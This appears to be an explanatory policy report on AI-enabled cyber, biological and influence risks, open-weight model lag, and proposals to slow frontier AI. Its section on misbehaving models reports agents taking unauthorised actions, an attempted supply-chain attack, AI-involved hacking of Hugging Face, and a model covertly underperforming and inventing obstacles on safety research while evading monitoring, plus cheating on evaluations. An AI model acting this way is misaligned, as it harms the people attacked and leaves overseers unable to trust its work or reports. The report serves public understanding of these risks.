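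Google suspects that most of the growth involves flaws that were already public, and that AI may help attackers exploit them before everyone has installed the fix. It has only a few confirmed cases of attackers using a flaw that AI discovered, and calls them an early indicator but not yet an established trend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*.

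Some attackers already use AI agents to reach many victims at once. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* cites an October 2026 Reuters report that one criminal's agents had broken into more than 100 companies. The British government called a later attack on its Department for Work and Pensions "AI-enabled", and some of the department's services were still offline a week afterwards.

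Even so, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began through four well-known routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to NCSC figures reported in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals. So far, AI seems to have increased the number of attempted attacks more clearly than it has changed the kinds of attack.

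A flaw can do much more damage when it affects something many systems share. In October 2026, several researchers working with AI found a way to attack PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites whose language can be identified. Many site owners, including governments, took their sites offline as a precaution until they could install a fix.

Cryptography is even more widely shared. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the methods and did not name the algorithms. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global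 agreement* reports that America's National Security Agency called such discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat".

This threat depends almost entirely on whether a model passes a threshold of capability. An algorithm can resist every attacker for decades and then fail everywhere once somebody finds the right mathematics. A model slightly too weak to find that mathematics poses no threat to the algorithm. Since two companies found weaknesses independently, others with models of similar strength could probably find some too.

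### Biology and influence campaigns

A threshold would matter most for biological misuse, where there is also the least evidence about how close AI is to one. In AISI's tests up to 2025, AI systems beat PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge. The systems also helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been out of their reach, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the UK's science ministry, DSIT.

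The laboratory result is the more important of the two, because knowledge is only one of the obstacles to making a weapon. It suggests that AI can give more people some of the necessary skills. But an attacker would also need materials, equipment and a long series of successful steps, and helping with ordinary laboratory work falls short of helping with all of that. Biological attacks are very rare, so any estimate of how much AI has raised the risk depends on tests and expert judgement, whereas cyberattacks happen every day and leave records that researchers can use to estimate trends.

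Blaise Metreweli, head of the British intelligence agency MI6, described rogue actors' use of AI to develop chemical or biological weapons as an "emerging" risk. Developers may be able to reduce this risk by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins, though further training may undo the effect.

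AI's contribution to influence campaigns has been more modest. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT, according to The Record. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently without the local staff realising, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread so widely that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. The social media comments they wrote with AI drew little attention.

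AI clearly made text easier to produce, which raises the number of attempts. But the parts that reached an audience relied on older methods, such as setting up a physical front organisation and getting editors to accept articles. Ten times as many comments achieve nothing if nobody reads them. Two campaigns that OpenAI caught are also a poor sample, since the most successful campaign may be one that nobody has noticed.

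### Access can spread faster than the frontier advances

An attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack. Once a dangerous capability exists, the number of people who can use it depends on price and access, and both can change quickly even if the best models stop improving.

If the cost of a simulated attack like Zero Energy fell 13-fold a year, as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has, a run that costs $168 now would cost about $13 in a year. An attacker with $10,000 could then make about 770 attempts instead of 60. That change would matter much more to the attacker than growth of 10 to 20 percent a year in the capability of the best models.

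The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do this for copies people have already downloaded. Users can also often remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. How soon dangerous capabilities become available without safeguards therefore depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the frontier.

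| Estimate | What it compares | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Several kinds of task | 5 to 22 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber skills | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| NCSC, December 2026, citing AISI | Open-weight releases | 4 to 6 months |

The 2024 figure comes from *Beyond the Binary* (2026). The current figure, from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, rests mainly on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on short security tasks. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, but AISI considers that comparison weaker because it has few networks to test on.

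Open-weight models can also be far cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, a closed model of similar skill.

Haigh expects open-weight models to match the cyber skills of the Astra models during 2027. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, and AISI puts the lag for open-weight models at four to seven months, which would mean a match between January and April 2027. It could take longer, because GLM-5.2 only matched models from before the large jump in April 2026, and AISI doesn't claim that open-weight developers will repeat that jump on the same schedule.

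If the best models improved more slowly, other models would be closer to them in capability, assuming they stayed the same number of months behind. With task length doubling every 4.7 months, a model that is four to seven months behind can handle tasks 36 to 55 percent as long as the best model can. If task length grew only 10 to 20 percent a year, that model could handle tasks 90 to 97 percent as long. Nearly everyone would then have a model close to the best one, with or without safeguards.

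Attackers also use closed models. Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used mostly closed AI to plan attacks, The New York Times found, according to Semafor. Safeguards on these models are improving. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, SecurityWeek reports. But a determined user can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59 percent of the time. (Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may ban the user before the tenth.)

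In its scenarios for 2030, the Government Office for Science likewise considers significant harm possible even without dramatic gains in capability. In "Open Frontier", where progress slows and open-weight models spread widely, many of the harms are hard to contain with security measures. In "Slow Burn", where capability grows just as slowly but adoption is lower, security measures contain most of the harms.

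### When the models themselves misbehave

The harms so far begin with a person who wants to cause them. AI agents can also cause harm that nobody intended, by pursuing a goal in a way their users did not authorise or by quietly not doing what they were asked.

At the end of 2025 this was mostly a concern about the future. AISI had seen early signs of the relevant abilities in controlled experiments, but none of the models it tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But in 2026, during a routine security test, agents that AISI was evaluating took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software or services they rely on.

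METR investigated another case, in which AI agents were involved in the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. It studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, played no part.

OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when they gave it certain safety research. They then gave it matched programming tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10 percent when it was safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

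The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. The behaviour is dangerous because the model hid it and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed it. A researcher who gets poor results from such a model could wrongly conclude that a safety method doesn't work.

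Not all comparisons between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors show models misbehaving more as they become more capable, though these cases might suggest that pattern.

| Behaviour | GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier OpenAI models | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations | More frequent | AISI |
| Covertly worse work on safety research | About 10 percent of items completed instead of 16; no gap in GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
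| Bypassing safety restrictions | Far less than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |

OpenAI trained these models differently, so capability isn't the only difference between them. The gap in safety research grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause. To separate the effects of capability and training, researchers would have to compare many models that vary in capability but had similar training, and nobody has published such a comparison. The measurements are also weakened by cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that cheats on a test of its abilities may also behave differently on a test of its conduct.

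AI agents could do more harm even if they become no more likely to misbehave. The four factors still apply, with running agents in place of human attackers. As models improve, companies run more agents and give them longer tasks and more access, and an agent that goes wrong can do more damage. If an agent had a 0.1 percent chance of taking an unauthorised action in each hour of work, the chance over a 40-hour task would be 3.9 percent. A developer who halved the hourly rate while tasks became 40 times as long would still see about 20 times as many incidents per task.

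## Would slower growth be safer, and could it be chosen?

Slower growth would probably be safer, because people would have more time to prepare for each new capability. The heads of the largest AI companies say they want a slower pace, and two of those companies have delayed work on new models by weeks. But nobody could enforce a limit of 10 to 20 percent a year today. Depending on the scale used to measure capability, such a limit could nearly stop progress or hardly affect it, and outsiders can't measure the best models closely enough to tell when a company has exceeded it.

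### What people could do with more time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei writes that slowing AI made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people much or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models show what can go wrong, and Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to make models behave as intended.

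Testing already lags behind AI capability. Chris Painter of METR warned that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in". According to Transformer's *Going in blind*, Claude Opus 4.6 had outgrown all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests when the company released it in February 2026. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees to judge whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job.

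Governments are even slower. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Claude Mythos, although it had no specific legal power to block a model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

Software owners need time to install fixes without breaking their systems, and workers need time to change jobs. In Korinek and colleagues' model of the US economy, wages close half of any gap each year, so after a single shock they would complete a third of the adjustment in seven months and 93 percent in 3.8 years.

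Extra time helps only if people use it well. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used 6 percent of its research and development compute for safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). If that share stayed the same, most of the extra time would go to making models more capable.

### How much notice a growth rate gives

Suppose a danger appears once models can finish tasks twice as long as they can today. People would have 7.3 years to prepare if task length grows 10 percent a year, 3.8 years if it grows 20 percent, and seven months if it doubles every seven months.

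| Growth in task length | Notice before it doubles | Notice if the true length is already 1.5 times the measured one | Growth during two years of lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent a year | 7.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.2 times |
| 20 percent a year | 3.8 years | 1.6 years | 1.4 times |
| Doubling every 7 months | 7 months | 2.9 months | 11 times |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 1.5 months | About 100 times |

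If the tests were accurate, a law that took two years to pass would come in time with growth of 10 or 20 percent a year, but 17 months too late if capability doubled every seven months. An error in the tests would shorten the warning time by the same proportion at every growth rate, but at the slower rates there would still be time to act.

Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this. If he is right and task length is what matters, AI would reach that point after task length doubles 1.7 to 3.3 times, at METR's latest pace. At 20 percent a year, that growth would take 6 to 13 years.

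There would be much less warning if the percentage applies to predictive skill, meaning one divided by a model's loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki writes that he expects new transformative capabilities when the loss on OpenAI's code falls from about 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. That fall would raise predictive skill by 9 to 12 percent, which would take 10 to 14 months at 10 percent a year and 5 to 7 months at 20 percent.

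### Could slowing down backfire?

A slowdown could lead to a sudden jump in capability once it ended. If a rule kept time horizons constant for three years while the world's AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, developers would end up with about 18 times as much compute. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, using all of it could lengthen time horizons 3.6-fold soon after the rule ended. If training had also become three times as efficient each year, the jump would be 16-fold. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI favoured developing advanced AI sooner partly because there would be less unused compute.

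The size of the jump would depend on whether companies kept buying chips and improving their methods while the limit lasted. They might buy fewer chips without better models to sell, though they would still need many to serve customers. Regulators could spread out the jump by relaxing the limit in steps. But a developer who broke the rules could make the whole jump at once, so the reward for cheating would grow the longer the limit lasted.

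Less careful developers could also catch up. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped for this reason, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American developers slowed to 20 percent growth a year while Chinese time horizons kept doubling every seven months, a lead of that size would disappear in about 7 to 14 months.

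That calculation assumes that Chinese developers could keep up their pace alone. They may not, because followers can train on a leader's output only while they are behind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that China would push the frontier much further itself. Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and making models harder to steal or copy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

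Slowing AI delays its benefits even if nobody cheats. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 50 years of AI's benefits (an invented figure), a one-year delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one fiftieth, or 2 percentage points.

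If time horizons grew 10 percent a year, the delay would be far longer. By the earlier calculation, AI would take 25 years instead of 2 to progress from 16-hour tasks to month-long ones. To be justified, that 23-year delay would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 46 percentage points. Amodei's argument for an extra year or two is therefore much stronger than any argument for decades of growth at 10 percent. The balance also depends on how many of the benefits require better models, since companies are still learning to use existing ones.

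Finally, slow change might never prompt anyone to act. Researchers had warned for years that AI would affect national security, but legislators did little. Transformer observes that Congress responds to crises more than to anything else. Amodei says he changed his mind in 2026 because progress suddenly accelerated and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The strength of this objection depends on whether slower progress would still produce visible warnings and whether governments would respond to them. Governments could reduce the problem by deciding in advance which test results will trigger which rules.

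### Attempts to set the pace

Pachocki wrote in early September 2026 that he expected AI laboratories to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026). Amodei's essay followed on 12 September with a plan in three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
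3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. OpenAI said it would admit evaluators too.

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, advised developers to "run as fast as you can".

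Other critics suspect a cartel. Il Foglio argues that a company gains from accepting a costly rule if the state then imposes it on competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that small companies would struggle most with the burden. Their burden would depend on who the rules cover. Anthropic's draft rules of June 2026 exempted developers with small budgets, though the rules could still discourage a small company from growing. A company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer, so its motives don't show whether the danger is real.

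Both leading companies held some work back. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a better model.

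Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If time horizons double every seven months, six weeks of progress lengthens them by about 15 percent. That delay is small compared with a 20 percent annual limit, which would stretch every seven-month doubling to 3.8 years. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company kept releasing models throughout the autumn. METR found that the pace of progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled, in a study still under way when Amodei called for a slowdown.

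### Waiting periods and thresholds

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The law would require developers to assess risks, submit to independent tests and admit evaluators. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which doesn't apply to safety work.

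A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would mainly prevent runaway acceleration. If AI's feedback into research is too weak to sustain itself, the wait would delay the extra progress but hardly change the long-run pace. If the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, the wait would allow at most four to six new generations of AI researchers a year. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26, if the company could train models that fast.

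Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, because they think even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people couldn't understand it. The limits would rise as safety measures improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

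OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and on other tests. Pachocki argues that perplexity has stayed informative while one benchmark after another became too easy. He concedes that companies use different texts, that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that it misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that a limit on perplexity alone would restrain the wrong models, because it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, IT之家 reports. He also thinks developers could easily game the measure. They might shift effort to reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want. Kaplan would combine capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring,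 measurements of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors and a waiting period.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. A ban wouldn't require setting a yearly growth rate, but somebody would still have to decide when a model had become too powerful.

### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to restrict what they produce can break American antitrust law, even if they have good reasons. Amodei therefore asked the government for a waiver that would let companies discuss joint limits. Altman said companies needn't wait for a waiver before starting safety work, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

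On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). An important question will be whether the companies agreed to act together or decided separately. Public support for the same idea is weaker evidence of an agreement than a shared limit on capability would be.

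A limit set by law would avoid much of this risk, because companies would be following a government's rule instead of an agreement with each other. It would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate, which is why Amodei calls regulation the most effective way to set the pace.

### Could a law limit growth to 10 to 20 percent a year?

Lawmakers would first have to choose a scale, and that choice would matter more than the percentage.

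| What the law limits | Recent growth | Effect of a limit of 10 to 20 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive skill on OpenAI's code | About 20 percent in 2026 | Between none and a halving of the pace |
| Best ECI score, now about 173 | 14 to 16 points a year | None, since it would allow 17 to 35 points |
| METR time horizon | About 10-fold a year | Progress nearly stops |
| Compute of the largest training run | About 5-fold a year | Compute nearly stops growing, but better methods could still lengthen time horizons 1.7-fold to 3-fold a year |

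A rule that sets a capability threshold is easier to write than one that limits growth to 15 percent a year. A threshold rule could bar developers from going beyond a certain model's level without specified safeguards. This only requires ranking models, which Lewis accepts that benchmark scores can do. Limiting growth to 15 percent would also require measuring how much more capable one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't show.

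Growth in capability would be hard to measure even on a scale with a true zero. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was so wide that the estimate could quadruple and still fall inside it. With a range that wide, nobody could tell 20 percent growth from 100 percent in a single year.

A limit would also give developers a reason to score badly. Today they want high scores, so testers mainly have to guard against inflated ones. Under a limit, a company could train a model on skills the test leaves out, or test it with poor supporting software. The model itself might covertly underperform, as GPT-6 Astra did on some safety research. Mowshowitz worries that companies could also game written risk reports. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework prepared to satisfy a California law and another that it treats as its real policy.

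Rules that covered only released models would miss the fastest progress, which happens inside the companies. Evaluators with full access could see it, but Mowshowitz reports that companies have given them less than the promised "employee-like access", partly to protect trade secrets. Companies can also change their own promises. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the company dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control.

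AI-assisted research is the hardest part to limit. Anthropic says Claude already leads 26 percent of its AI research and development. Even if a regulator stopped the company from training a stronger model, thousands of agents could keep finding better methods to use once the limit was raised. A ban on using AI for capability research would need to separate it clearly from safety work, but some work serves both purposes. Better tools for monitoring agents, for example, make the agents safer but also let a company give them more to do.

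A waiting period is easier to check. Evaluators with access to a company's computer logs could see whether a model worked on its successor before a given date. They wouldn't need to know how capable the model was, though they would still have to judge which work counted as safety research.

Any such law would bind only the companies under its jurisdiction. The United States and China have taken a first step towards cooperation with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.
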